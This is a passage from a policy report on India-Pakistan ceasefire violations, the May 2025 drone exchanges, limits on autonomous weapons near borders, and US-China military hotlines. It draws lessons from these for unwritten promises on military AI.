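| 2003 | 2,841 | 11 |
| 2004 | 4 | 6 |
| 2005 | 6 | 9 |
| 2006 | 3 | 9 |
| 2007 | 21 | 18 |
| 2008 | 86 | 30 |
| 2009 | 35 | 46 |
| 2010 | 70 | 113 |
| 2011 | 62 | 104 |
| 2012 | 114 | 252 |
| 2013 | 347 | 464 |
| 2014 | 583 | 315 |
| 2015 | 405 | 248 |
| 2016 | 449 | 382 |
| 2017 | about 971 | 1,299 by late October |
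| 2018 | 2,140 | – |
| 2019 | 3,479 | – |
| 2020 | 5,133 | – |
| 2021 | 664 by June | – |
| 2022 | 1 | – |

Jacob compiled the figures up to 2016 from official statements. The Pakistani army's figure for 2017 comes from the Carnegie Endowment. India's figure for 2017, 971, is the home ministry's total of 6,942 for 2013 to August 2019 minus the figures for the other years. South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Nearly 7000 CFA violations by Pakistan in Jammu and Kashmir, says RTI* gives that total. Rediff's *Only 6 ceasefire violations by Pakistan along LoC since February* (2021) reports the ministry's totals for 2018 to 2020, and Daily Excelsior's *Steep decline in incidents of cross-border firing by Pakistan in J&K* has the figure for early 2021. The last entry is from Clary, who notes that Pakistan does not routinely release totals.

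The 2003 counts probably differ because Pakistan counted only the five weeks after the ceasefire, while India counted a whole year of firing. The two totals for 2011 to early 2017 are close, at 1,996 for India and 1,922 for Pakistan, but the counts for single years are not. In 2012 Pakistan counted more than twice as many violations as India, and in 2014 India counted nearly twice as many as Pakistan. Both countries' counts could be right, because each was counting the other army's firing.

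The trend is more reliable than any single figure. Both counts rose from single digits in the mid-2000s to several hundred a year after 2012. Jacob also counted violations reported in daily newspapers and found 57 in the Indian press for 2016, about one-eighth of the official total.

### Bunkers, new battalions and cricket

India says Pakistani soldiers fire to cover militants crossing the line, while Pakistan accuses India of firing without provocation. Happymon Jacob doubted that either explanation was complete. He interviewed 80 to 85 serving and retired officers, at least 30 of them Pakistani, and visited the line with both armies, as he recalls in South Asian Voices' *Happymon Jacob on India-Pakistan Relations, Ceasefire Violations, Track II Dialogues*.

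India's data do not fit well with its explanation that infiltration causes ceasefire violations. The home ministry estimated more than 500 infiltration attempts in every year from 2004 to 2007, when there was almost no firing across the line. In 2015 it estimated 121 attempts and counted 405 violations. Some firing covers infiltrators, and one retired Indian colonel estimated that half of it does, but infiltration alone cannot explain the rise in violations.

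The officers Jacob interviewed blamed construction above all for ceasefire violations. A 1949 agreement bars new defences within 500 yards of the line. India says the 1972 agreement replaced it, but both armies still invoke the 500-yard rule and break it. They build because a new bunker lets soldiers see further and hold their ground in a war, and they work at night, under camouflage. The other side usually judges the distance by eye, and may not be able to tell whether the soldiers are building a new bunker or repairing an old one after the snow. If the builders ignore an objection, the other side may open fire.

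Another trigger is what officers call "testing the new boys". In July 2014 a new battalion of India's Border Security Force arrived at the Pittal post in the Jammu sector. According to Indian officers there, the Pakistan Rangers began sniping at it within ten days. The Indians fired back, one man died on each side, and the shooting went on for 45 days. Soldiers have also fired into the air to celebrate a cricket victory or a festival and drawn fire in return.

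Jacob concluded that higher commanders generally do not plan or order the violations, but some of his own interviews complicate this. Sikander Afzal, a retired Pakistani general, told him that a battalion needs permission from above to use mortars, and that top leaders can halt the firing within an hour. If that is right, a lieutenant may start a fight, but someone more senior must be allowing it if it lasts a week. Carnegie Endowment's *Ceasefire Violations in Kashmir* (2018) likewise shifts the explanation from Jacob's local causes to political ones.

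### When leaders wanted quiet

The generals' call in 2003 came after months of political work. India's prime minister offered talks in April, the heads of the two main intelligence agencies held secret discussions, and in August Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, said he was interested in a ceasefire.

In September 2013 prime ministers Manmohan Singh and Nawaz Sharif asked their generals to restore the ceasefire, and in December the two DGMOs met for the first time in fourteen years. India's count of violations still rose by two-thirds the next year. Many Indian observers and some Pakistani ones thought the Pakistani army was using firing along the line to keep Sharif from moving closer to India. Jacob, whom Clary cites, also blames India's ruling party, the BJP, for the heavy firing of autumn 2014, which he sees as a show of toughness before state elections.

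In May 2018 the Indian and Pakistani armies promised to "fully implement" the 2003 ceasefire. India's monthly count of violations fell from over 250 to under 40 that summer, then climbed to nearly 300 in 2019. Clary thinks the BJP probably feared looking weak before a national election, though he admits the failure is hard to explain.

The 2021 ceasefire apparently also began in secret. Indian newspapers reported that Ajit Doval, the national security adviser, had run talks with Pakistan for months. His Pakistani counterpart, Moeed Yusuf, called the reports "baseless", but Clary finds that the wording of his denials does not rule out much of the story. Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister at the time, later said that the army had pressed him to stop comparing India's leader to Hitler because it might endanger the back channel. Khan had fallen out with the army by then, but he had no obvious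 reason to invent secret talks under his own government.

We don't know what the negotiators promised each other. They may have discussed local triggers, since Yusuf knew the research. He and Ashbridge had praised Jacob's book in *Understanding violence along LoC* (2019).

Pakistan's army chief, Qamar Javed Bajwa, had commanded troops on the line. On 2 February 2021 he called publicly for peace "in all directions". The joint statement took effect on the night of 24 February. India had recorded 380 ceasefire violations in January and 278 in February. It recorded none in March and six in the next three months.

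### What the decision explains

In March 2021 the bunkers were still there, the fence still needed repair after the snow, and each army still had its pride, but firing dropped. Those things were therefore not enough to cause it. Orders from the top very probably caused the drop, as the sceptics would expect. Jacob wrote in 2017 that the ceasefire tends to hold while the two governments are making progress in talks, but after 2021 it held for four years with no open dialogue, which weakens that part of his account.

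Some of the drop could be a change in reporting, because two governments that want quiet have reason to ignore a stray burst of fire. But reporting cannot explain all of it. In 2020 the firing killed 46 people and injured almost 200 on the Indian side, according to Himal Southasian, and Clary describes a dramatic improvement for villagers after February 2021.

Political decisions do not explain the slow decline of the first ceasefire so well. India's count of violations rose from 3 in 2006 to 114 in 2012 while Singh was still trying to talk to Pakistan, and there is no sign that anyone ordered the firing to resume. A 2015 Stimson Center study by Julia Thompson, which Jacob cites, found no significant relationship between diplomatic progress and violations from 2005 to 2015. Most likely, an order from the top can stop the firing within days, but bunkers and troop rotations gradually erode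 the ceasefire once leaders stop paying attention, even if nobody decides to let it fail.

The order also has to come from people the soldiers obey. In 2013 the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers wanted the firing to stop but apparently could not make that happen, whereas in 2021 Pakistan's army chief wanted it to stop.

Clary thinks a lasting ceasefire also requires a threat from elsewhere. In 2003, Musharraf was worried about militants inside Pakistan. After the deaths at Galwan in 2020, India moved several divisions from the Pakistani front to the Chinese one, and quiet in the west made that move safer. The condition is plausible, but many things could count as a threat. Clary suggests that international pressure on Pakistan may have served as the threat during the ceasefire of 2000–01, which still collapsed.

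### Spring 2025 and the line since

Clary warned in early 2024 that a terrorist attack could end the ceasefire even if nobody in Pakistan's leadership had decided on more violence. Within days of the Pahalgam attack in April 2025, soldiers were firing across the line, and the strikes followed in May. Clary had also suggested reopening formal talks, partly so that an angry government would have something other than the ceasefire to break off. In April 2025 India suspended another agreement, the Indus Waters Treaty, but the ceasefire collapsed anyway.

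He had also expected the ceasefire to be at risk if tension between India and China eased. The two countries settled their patrol dispute in October 2024, six months before the ceasefire collapsed, and Hindustan Times' *Chinese troop deployment along LAC fell in 2025, says defence ministry report* (2026) describes a further easing. But the attack at Pahalgam is enough to explain the collapse, and firing has not returned to the scale of 2020 despite the lower Chinese troop numbers.

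Since the two DGMOs agreed to stop fighting on 10 May 2025, the reported incidents have been small. On 13 June 2026 the two armies exchanged fire in the Balakot sector of Poonch district (not the Balakot that India bombed in 2019), according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਪਾਕਿਸਤਾਨ ਨੇ ਪੁਣਛ 'ਚ LoC 'ਤੇ ਕੀਤੀ ਗੋਲ਼ੀਬਾਰੀ* (2026). Five weeks later they fired at each other for about ninety minutes at Tarkundi, in Rajouri district. Prahaar's *Infiltration Bid Foiled In J&K* (2026) called this the first firing since the war, but the Poonch exchange came earlier.

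Indian reports of that night in Rajouri also disagree about who began it. According to Free Press Journal's *Indian Army Opens Fire After Suspicious Movement Along Rajouri LoC*, officials said that Indian troops opened fire at about 10 pm on 17 July after seeing suspected militants, and drew small-arms fire from across the line. The Hindi news site Pratahkal reported that Pakistan fired heavily and India responded. Nobody was hurt. If the officials are right, Pakistan could count the night as an Indian violation, and India could still blame Pakistan for the militants and the return fire.

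In November Indian troops fired about two dozen rounds at another suspicious movement in Poonch, according to Free Press Journal's *Army Fires Two Dozen Rounds After Suspicious Movement Along LoC*. India has good reason to keep shooting at suspected infiltrators, so the quiet depends on Pakistani troops not mistaking such shots for an attack. *One year after their brief war, how close are India and Pakistan* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reports that trust between the two governments is still low.

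### Promises about AI that nobody has signed

The promise that Scott Bessent reported in November, to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, is also unwritten. An unwritten promise between enemies can work, as the ceasefire on the Line of Control did for years at a time. Clary points out that the ceasefire carries little political risk because each side can check on the other without inspectors and answer a breach at once.

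Bessent's promise has neither advantage. A Pakistani sentry can hear an Indian rifle fire, but an American officer watching a Chinese drone cannot tell whether a person chose its target. If Washington suspected that Beijing had removed people from the decision, replying in kind would mean doing the same, which would leave both countries less safe.

Signing the ceasefire would add less than it seems to. The nuclear agreements between India and Pakistan are signed, but the Stimson Center finds that they are easy to reverse, nobody monitors them, and leaving one would have few consequences. One of them has nevertheless lasted more than three decades. A written text could help more by settling the small questions that gradually weaken a promise. On the Line of Control, soldiers who fire at something on their own side at night are supposed to send up a red flare, so that the other army knows the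 shots are not meant for it. The two armies have very few such shared procedures, and Jacob would write more, on repairs, accidental fire and movement at night.

The AI equivalent of a bunker dispute might be an American company's agent scanning Chinese servers for security flaws, which the company considers research and the servers' owners consider the start of a break-in. The two governments could agree in advance on how such an agent must identify itself and when it must stop. They would also need to agree on how to count incidents. If an agent tried ten thousand passwords in one night, American officials might report one incident and Chinese officials ten thousand, and each government might then accuse the other of lying.

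Leaders can also promise restraint only from those who obey them. Bajwa commanded the soldiers who were shooting, but companies own many of the AI agents that could cause trouble, and criminals will run some of them. If a gang used a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, the United States would face the kind of pressure India faced after Pahalgam, even if China had kept all its promises. India declined to formalise the ceasefire because it wanted to be free to respond to militants. The United States and China might refuse a binding promise on AI for the same reason, unless the agreement specified what each must do about attackers on its own territory.

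## Drones, and limits on autonomous systems near borders

The Indian and Pakistani air forces must each apply a week ahead to fly a military aircraft through the other country's airspace, giving the names of the captain and a standby captain and the number of crew. These conditions, in an appendix to the 1991 airspace agreement (text held by PA-X), make no allowance for an aircraft without a captain. By their own counts, India and Pakistan sent hundreds of drones at each other in four days in May 2025.

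### What the rules of the 1990s cover

The 1991 agreement sorts aircraft by role. "Combat aircraft" include fighters, bombers, reconnaissance aircraft, jet trainers and armed helicopters. Unarmed transport aircraft and unarmed helicopters may fly closer to the border than combat aircraft, and so may air observation post aircraft, the light planes from which officers direct artillery fire.

India and China agreed to a similar rule in 1996. ICPS (1997), a fact sheet, summarises it as a ban on combat aircraft within ten kilometres of the Line of Actual Control unless the other side is notified first. The 1996 list of combat aircraft ends with "other armed aircraft", which the 1991 list does not include.

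| Type of aircraft | India and Pakistan, 1991 | India and China, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Combat, including reconnaissance | 10 km from the other's airspace; 5 km if flying from eight listed airfields | 10 km from the line, or closer with notice |
| Unarmed transport aircraft and helicopters | 1 km | Up to the line |
| Aerial survey | Within 1 km if the other side has the details first | Up to the line |
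| Drones | No mention | No mention |

Suppose an Indian battalion flies a two-kilogram camera drone two kilometres from the Line of Control to see whether Pakistani soldiers are repairing a bunker or building a new one. The text of the agreement supports three readings of this flight. Pakistan could call the drone a reconnaissance aircraft, which must stay ten kilometres back. India could compare it to an air observation post aircraft, which does much the same job and may fly as close as one kilometre. The battalion could also call the flight an aerial survey, which may go closer still if India sends the details first.

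The agreement is also unclear about whose drones it covers. Its preamble refers to the two air forces, and its distance limits apply to "military aircraft of both the forces". India's Border Security Force reports to the home ministry, so a lawyer could argue that the agreement does not cover its drones.

Armed drones are an easier case. The 1996 phrase "other armed aircraft" covers them, and few people would accept that a drone carrying a bomb is exempt from the 1991 rule because it has no pilot aboard. But a strict reading that included small unarmed drones would ground most of those at the front, because a quadcopter that can fly only a few kilometres from its operator is no use for surveillance from ten kilometres back. Neither army is likely to want that reading applied to itself. India and China would also have to agree on where to measure the ten kilometres from.

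### Lost drones, spy drones and smugglers

In December 2017 China's Western Theatre Command announced that an Indian drone had entered Chinese airspace and crashed, and called this a violation of China's sovereignty. India's defence ministry replied that the drone had been on a training flight over Indian territory when its operators lost contact with it because of a technical fault, and that it then crossed the line in Sikkim. According to the ministry, Indian border troops immediately asked the Chinese to help find it, and the Chinese sent back its location.

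The two armies had ended a ten-week stand-off at Doklam, a nearby plateau, only that August, so both had reason to be suspicious. The public statements were angry, but the exchange between the soldiers worked. In 2022, by contrast, India said nothing for two days about its stray missile. An unarmed drone is less embarrassing than a cruise missile, and India needed Chinese help to find where the drone had landed.

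On the Line of Control, drones have mostly caused arguments over who owned them. In July 2015 Pakistan's army said it had shot down an Indian spy drone. India's forces denied losing one, and India's foreign secretary said the one in the photographs looked like a commercially available Chinese model. Smugglers and militants also fly such drones. In June 2021 two small drones dropped explosives on an Indian air force station at Jammu, slightly injuring two people. India suspected militants based in Pakistan. The two armies had renewed their ceasefire four months earlier, and it survived the attack, perhaps partly because nobody could show that a soldier had sent the drones.

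According to the Stimson Center, until 2025 drone use between the two countries was sporadic and neither military had used drones to damage the other.

### The drone exchanges of May 2025

India sent many of its drones to find and destroy Pakistan's air defences. A radar reveals its position when it transmits, so a crew that switches one on to shoot at a cheap drone may lose a far more expensive radar. The Diplomat's *The First India-Pakistan Drone War* (2025) describes drones that detected radar signals and sent the radars' positions to Indian command centres.

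Pakistan's crews saw the danger and held back their missiles. They set up decoy radars, jammed some of the drones and shot down others with 35-millimetre guns. Ahmad (2026), writing for a Pakistani think tank, adds that they waited for the drones to use up their endurance before firing at them below 3,000 feet.

Pakistan used cheaper drones. Narang (2025), writing for an Indian military think tank, thinks Pakistan had learned from Ukraine that larger drones do badly against good air defences. It relied instead on the Songar, a small armed Turkish drone, and the Yiha-III, a Turkish loitering munition. Two Pakistani sources told Daily Sabah that Pakistan also used the Pakistani-made Shahpar-II. Indian newspapers later reported that attack and surveillance drones had flown hidden among swarms of basic ones, which may have been meant to clutter radar screens. Indian officials credited much of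 the defence to Cold War anti-aircraft guns linked to modern radars.

| Time | India's account | Pakistan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan sent drones and missiles at 15 places | Denied any such attack |
| Morning of 8 May | India hit air-defence radars and knocked out one at Lahore | India sent about 30 drones; one got through, and four soldiers were hurt |
| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones at 36 places; India hit another radar in reply | Denied any such attack; shot down 48 Indian drones |
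| Night of 9–10 May | Pakistan attacked air bases and supply sites, and Indian defences stopped it | Sent drones at airfields, ammunition depots and bases |

The Pakistani figures are consistent with each other. The Diplomat counts 30 Indian drones in the first wave and 48 in the second, and Ahmad gives the same total of 78 for the first two days. Pakistani state media claimed 77 were shot down, which leaves the one that got through. The figures' consistency is only weak evidence that they are accurate, though, since they probably all come from the same military spokesman.

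India's numbers are harder to accept. A Border Security Force spokesman claimed that 413 drones were shot down in the state of Rajasthan alone, which The Diplomat calls unrealistic. A total of several hundred across the whole front is easier to believe if most were the basic drones the newspapers described.

Pakistan's denials are even weaker. The Stimson Center found videos and eyewitness accounts of Indian guns and missiles firing on both nights when Pakistan said it had sent nothing, though it found no photographs of drone wreckage taken the following mornings.

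### What the drones did to the escalation

The Modern War Institute at West Point calls the exchange "carefully calibrated". Joshua White, a former American official, disagrees in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025). He thinks much of the fighting was improvised and doubts both governments' later claims to have managed the risks. India did choose its first drone targets with some care. It hit air defences and announced that it had responded in the same domain and with the same intensity as Pakistan. But a calibrated response helps only if the other side can tell what it is responding to.

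According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, India repeatedly described its waves of drones as responses to Pakistani attacks, which Pakistan's military had denied. The Stimson Center reports that on 8 May some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before. Even Pakistanis who believed India's version could see that India had responded to raids on fairly small cities by attacking Karachi and Lahore, the two largest in Pakistan. Pakistan could deny the attacks more easily because drones have no crew. A crewed aircraft shot down over Amritsar would have left a pilot to show on camera, as in 2019, when Pakistan held an Indian pilot for two days.

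White describes a rough ladder of weapons that the two armies seem to share. Artillery fire across the Line of Control is near the bottom because both sides are used to it. Ballistic missiles are at the top, partly because they could foreshadow the use of nuclear weapons. Drones occupy "a murky middle ground". Neither military reacted to the nightly waves of drones with extreme alarm, which suggests that commanders can use them without provoking a much larger response.

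White worries more about the drones' targets than about the drones themselves. An army that is losing its radars may think a larger attack is coming and that it has to act while it can still detect one. The concern was well founded in May 2025, because each radar India destroyed would have made a later Indian air campaign easier, according to the Stimson Center. White also points out that officials on both sides used "drones" and "missiles" loosely, which in a crisis could make an attack seem more serious than it was.

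Drones probably made the second and third days of fighting more likely. After the crewed air battle of 7 May, both air forces had reason to keep their pilots in their own airspace, and the Stimson Center found no evidence that either side's crewed aircraft entered the other's airspace at any point. Without drones, a government that wanted to act on the night of 7 May would have had to choose between missiles, shelling and restraint. Some governments would have chosen restraint, but others would have fired missiles, in which case the drones allowed two days for diplomacy.

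The 1991 distances had no visible effect on any of this, which is unsurprising for an airspace rule during an air war. But a government that sends an uncrewed weapon over a border may not count that as a crossing. The Indian government's account, published by India's Press Information Bureau on 14 May 2025, says that Indian forces struck "without crossing the Line of Control or international boundary". A few pages later, it praises the loitering munitions that destroyed radars and missile systems in Pakistan.

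### How much the machines decided for themselves

As far as anyone outside the two militaries can tell, very little of what flew in May 2025 was autonomous in the sense that worries arms control specialists. The exception may be the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. After an operator launches it towards an area, it searches for radar signals and dives at a source without anyone approving the target. The Indian press reported that India had used it, and *Silent Wings Over Vermilion Skies* (Pradhan, 2025), an Indian brief written days after the ceasefire, discusses how.

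The Harop, a newer version, is harder to classify. BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* describes both it and the older version as capable of autonomous reconnaissance and strikes. The New Arab writes that the Harop attacks on command from its operator. Both descriptions can be true, because one weapon can have a mode in which a person watches the video and decides whether to strike, and another in which it follows a radar signal by itself.

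| System | Used by | What the machine can do alone | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | India, by press accounts | Find a radar and attack it | How many India launched, and how tightly it limited the search area |
| Harop | India | Search and, in one mode, attack | Which mode India used |
| Songar | Pakistan | Follow a route; a person fires the weapon | What it did when jamming cut the link |
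| Yiha-III | Pakistan | Fly to a target and explode | Whether anyone could redirect it in flight |
| Akash | India | Engage several aircraft or drones at once in an "autonomous mode" | Whether India switched that mode on |

The air-defence missile system Akash, in the last row, is easy to overlook because people who worry about autonomous weapons think first of attackers. The Press Information Bureau lists its autonomous mode as a selling point. A crew facing fifty drones has little time to approve each shot. But if such a system mistook a passenger aircraft for a drone, the result could be as bad as a mistaken attack.

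Jamming makes the question of autonomy more urgent, because a drone that needs its operator becomes useless when the other side cuts the radio link. Designers therefore have a strong reason to build drones that can continue without an operator. Nobody outside India's military knows whether a person was controlling the Indian weapon that may have come down on the Kirana Hills.

All three countries are putting more software into their border forces. India's Press Information Bureau says the future lies in "autonomous drones with AI-driven decision-making" and that India is already preparing for it, with more than 550 drone companies in its industry federation. India's home ministry opened two stretches of "smart fence" near Jammu in 2018, where cameras, radars and ground sensors feed a control room. Pakistan's air force set up a centre for artificial intelligence in 2020. China has revealed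 less, but its state media showed drones carrying hot meals to troops on the Tibetan plateau in September 2020. Indian television reported in 2021, citing unnamed sources, that China had moved dozens of armed ground robots to Tibet.

Surveillance software can affect the firing, although none of this shows that a machine near either line now chooses whom to shoot. Indian soldiers on the Line of Control shoot at "suspicious movement". If a fence detects more movement, some of it cattle, Pakistani sentries will hear shots on more nights and wonder whom they are meant for.

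### Limits on where a drone may be

Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 paper has the fullest list of possible limits. It draws on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 and on prize law, which European states developed from the twelfth century to govern the capture of ships in wartime. Like drones out of radio contact, captains of warships and privateers could not consult their governments, sometimes for months. Prize law therefore set rules for which ships they could attack, how to mark their own, when to use force, and how to treat a captured crew.

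The simplest limit is an area that drones may not enter. The Diplomat proposes a five-kilometre strip along the line between India and Pakistan, similar to the buffer zones in Ladakh. The strip would be easy to draw because officers from both armies already accept the map of the Line of Control. Small drones are harder to spot than patrols, especially in mountains, but a camera or a sentry can sometimes see one, and detecting a violation doesn't require knowing what software the drone runs.

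Smugglers would fly drones through the strip every night, but the rule could allow for this by letting either army shoot down any drone it finds there. If neither army may fly in the strip, no one has to prove who sent the drone. A Pakistani sentry who shot down a quadcopter would not have to accuse India of sending it.

The greater obstacle to an agreement is that India wants to watch the border area for militants, and would lose more than Pakistan by giving up its drones there. According to The Diplomat, an agreement is almost impossible for political reasons. Experts and officials interviewed by DW called for new tactics against cheap drones, which suggests there will be more machines at the border.

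Horowitz and Scharre argue that no-go areas are most needed where governments disagree about who owns the land, but that a government that keeps its drones out of such a place may seem to weaken its claim. They think no-go areas work best where the two sides already agree that a place is disputed and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart. The patrol zones in Ladakh meet both conditions, but most of the Line of Actual Control meets neither.

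### Marks, encounters, approval and recall

Marking would have helped in 2015. If each army's drones had broadcast an identifying number by radio, Pakistan could have asked India about a particular machine, and India could have denied owning it more credibly. Horowitz and Scharre propose a more ambitious mark that would show how much a drone does by itself. They compare it with a fighter pilot who tips a wing to let an opponent see the missiles underneath. The opponent can see that the missiles are there, but a light that means "a person is in control" doesn't prove that a person is. The same Harop may also be under a person's control and, an hour later, be searching on its own. Horowitz and Scharre add that operators have sometimes misunderstood how their own automated systems worked, so a stranger reading a coloured light would do worse.

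Rules for encounters govern visible behaviour. India and China could agree that a drone must keep 500 metres from any patrol, must not follow one, and must leave when soldiers signal it away with a flare. An officer with binoculars could judge whether a drone had followed each rule. These rules would extend the 2013 promise not to tail patrols to drones, and would be easier to keep than that promise because they depend on the drone's distance from the soldiers, not on where the Line of Actual Control runs.

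Rules about shooting are more complicated. Horowitz and Scharre's rule that drones should fire only if fired upon suits a drone with a gun, but it works poorly for a loitering munition, which attacks by crashing into its target. An observer who sees one dive has no time to find out whether it is attacking or just falling. The two sides would also have to define "fire". Pakistan's crews stopped some Indian drones by jamming them, and if a drone's software treated jamming as an attack, it might shoot back at a side that considered jamming a milder response.

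Campaigners care most about requiring a person to approve each use of force, but this limit is the hardest to check because a strike that an officer approved looks the same on the ground as one that software chose. A strike that hits a truck two seconds after the truck appears probably had no human approval, but a slower strike doesn't show that a person approved it. Horowitz and Scharre propose a promise of human approval only for nuclear launches. They also propose keeping nuclear weapons off any uncrewed aircraft or vessel that can return to base. Satellites could help to check this, since an analyst can often tell whether an aircraft has a cockpit.

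Recall on request may be the most useful limit that nobody has tried. One side would telephone to say that a drone was over its post, and the other would have to turn it round within, say, fifteen minutes. The caller could see whether the drone left. If it stayed, the caller would know that the other side either would not keep its promise or had lost control of the drone.

On the evening of 10 May 2025, hours after the two DGMOs had agreed to stop firing, people in Srinagar and other Indian cities heard explosions and saw drones overhead. India and Pakistan accused each other of breaking the agreement. Some of the drones may have followed orders that a commander gave after the ceasefire, and others may have come from units that had not yet heard of it. Neither government has published what it knows. Horowitz and Scharre mention the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American soldiers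 fought in January 1815 because they had not heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty in Europe. A drone that has lost contact with its operator would likewise not receive an order to stop.

A drone cannot be recalled once its radio link fails, as happened in Sikkim in 2017. The two armies could agree on a fallback, such as having a drone that loses its link turn away from the line and fly home. Outsiders cannot check the software for that instruction, but over several accidents they can see whether lost drones tend to turn back or keep going. An army planning to move men at night could also abuse recall by first asking the other side to withdraw its drones, so a government would probably agree to recall only drones that had crossed the line.

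These limits seem to follow the pattern of the border agreements. Rules about where a machine is and what it visibly does have a reasonable chance of working, though they will need shared procedures for accidents. Rules about whether a person or a machine made a decision will depend on trust, or on one government showing the other its records after an incident. Those records are easy to edit. The approach has attracted some Chinese interest. In 2020 Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, argued in print for American and Chinese measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

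### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms, agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries had wanted a commitment to legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to Reuters in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russian objections over procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

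The drafters can build on a text that a group of government experts with a Dutch chair has been revising since 2024. By September 2026, 76 states had backed it as a basis for negotiation, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions for campaigners. Seventy of those states were among the convention's 128 parties. But the parties decide by consensus, so a majority is not enough to adopt the text. Some observers and former officers therefore want governments to consider negotiating outside the UN framework.

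India, Pakistan and China are all parties, which gives each a veto. Pakistan has called for a binding ban for more than a decade and, according to Automated Decision Research, was among the three most frequent speakers at the experts' session in March 2026. India, which also spoke often, has argued that binding rules would be premature. China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. A weaker army facing a richer neighbour has an obvious interest in a ban, and the positions of India and Pakistan look much as one would expect from their defence budgets.

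Even a binding treaty in 2028 would not cover most of what happens near these borders. The talks concern weapons that identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight. A treaty would probably cover the Harpy, and might cover Akash in its autonomous mode. It would not cover the Indian drone that crashed on the Chinese side of the line in 2017, the quadcopter that Pakistan shot down in 2015, whoever owned it, or a Songar fired by a soldier two kilometres away.

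## How similar measures have fared between the United States and China

In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, near the unarmed survey ship that had launched it. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese crew acknowledged the Americans' radio requests to return it and then ignored them. Nobody seems to have used the telephone link between the two defence ministries, set up eight years earlier. China returned the drone five days later.

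The United States and China have been setting up military channels since 1998 and have had several serious crises in which to use them. The AI incident channel will therefore not be their first for dealing with awkward accidents.

### What the two governments have set up

| Year | Arrangement | Kind | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Communication | Officers meet every year to discuss safety at sea and in the air |
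| 1998 | Leaders' hotline | Communication | A secure telephone line between the two presidents |
| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Communication | The defence ministries arrange calls, since 2015 also by video |
| 2014 | Memorandum on major military activities | Notification | Each side may tell the other about exercises and changes of policy |
| 2014 | Memorandum on encounters | Limit on forces | Rules of behaviour for ships that meet and, since 2015, for aircraft |
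| 2016 | Cybercrime hotline | Communication | A line for hacking cases and related matters |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | Communication | Defence officials discuss how to talk in a crisis |

The maritime agreement provides for meetings but has no rules for captains, which came sixteen years later in the memorandum on encounters. Under that memorandum, ships should tell each other by radio what they are about to do, keep a safe distance and avoid simulated attacks, such as aiming a gun. Pilots should not make rude gestures. Neither 2014 memorandum is legally binding, and the one on encounters gives no figure for a safe distance, so two pilots can disagree about whether one of them broke it. India and Pakistan did include a figure, 10 km, in their agreement.

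A call between the defence ministries on the Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. Suppose an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate collide at six on a Monday morning. The captains can immediately sort out by radio who needs help, but neither can speak for his government about whether the collision was deliberate. Even if the Pentagon requests a call right away, the ministers can speak on Wednesday morning at the earliest, and only if Beijing agrees. By then, news programmes in both countries will have been showing video of the collision for two days.

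American officials first proposed this link in the early 2000s, and the Chinese agreed to it only in February 2008.

### Calls that nobody answered

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said the bombing was a mistake caused by old maps. Bill Clinton tried to telephone China's president, Jiang Zemin, who refused the call for several days. China also suspended contacts between the two militaries.

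When India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake in 2022, it had an explanation but kept quiet. In 1999 the Americans were eager to explain their bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but Jiang did not want to hear it. Crowds were throwing stones at the American embassy in Beijing, and taking the call would have forced him to accept an apology that few Chinese believed or reject it in person. Military contacts resumed the following January.

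On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the EP-3 landed on a Chinese airfield with 24 people on board. China's foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer the American ambassador, according to Freeman and McFarland, and calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, according to Elmgren and Koh. According to the South China Morning Post, the collision exposed the limits of the maritime agreement that the two governments had signed three years earlier to avoid this kind of accident. The agreement gave officers an annual meeting but no procedure to follow during an incident. China released the crew after eleven days, once the ambassador had signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry". That September, officers from both sides held a special meeting under the agreement to discuss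 how to prevent another collision.

China has also cut off contacts over disputes that didn't involve an accident. It suspended military exchanges in 2008 and again in 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2014, after the United States charged Chinese military officers with hacking, China pulled out of the two countries' cybersecurity working group, where officials might have discussed the case. This may be the closest precedent for an argument over a runaway AI agent, because it was a dispute about who had done what inside a computer network.

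The widest suspension followed the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the most senior US officer, Mark Milley, both tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed. China's foreign ministry then announced eight countermeasures, which included cancelling talks between regional commanders, annual policy talks between the defence ministries, and maritime safety meetings. Those safety meetings were meant to prevent collisions, which were unusually likely that week because China was holding its largest exercises around Taiwan in decades. China never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link, but Elmgren and Koh think the other cancellations made the link unusable.

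The other five countermeasures affected civilian cooperation on subjects such as drug trafficking and climate change. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI incident channel partly because military contacts are easily disrupted. Military contacts are probably more exposed, but in 2022 China suspended civilian ones too.

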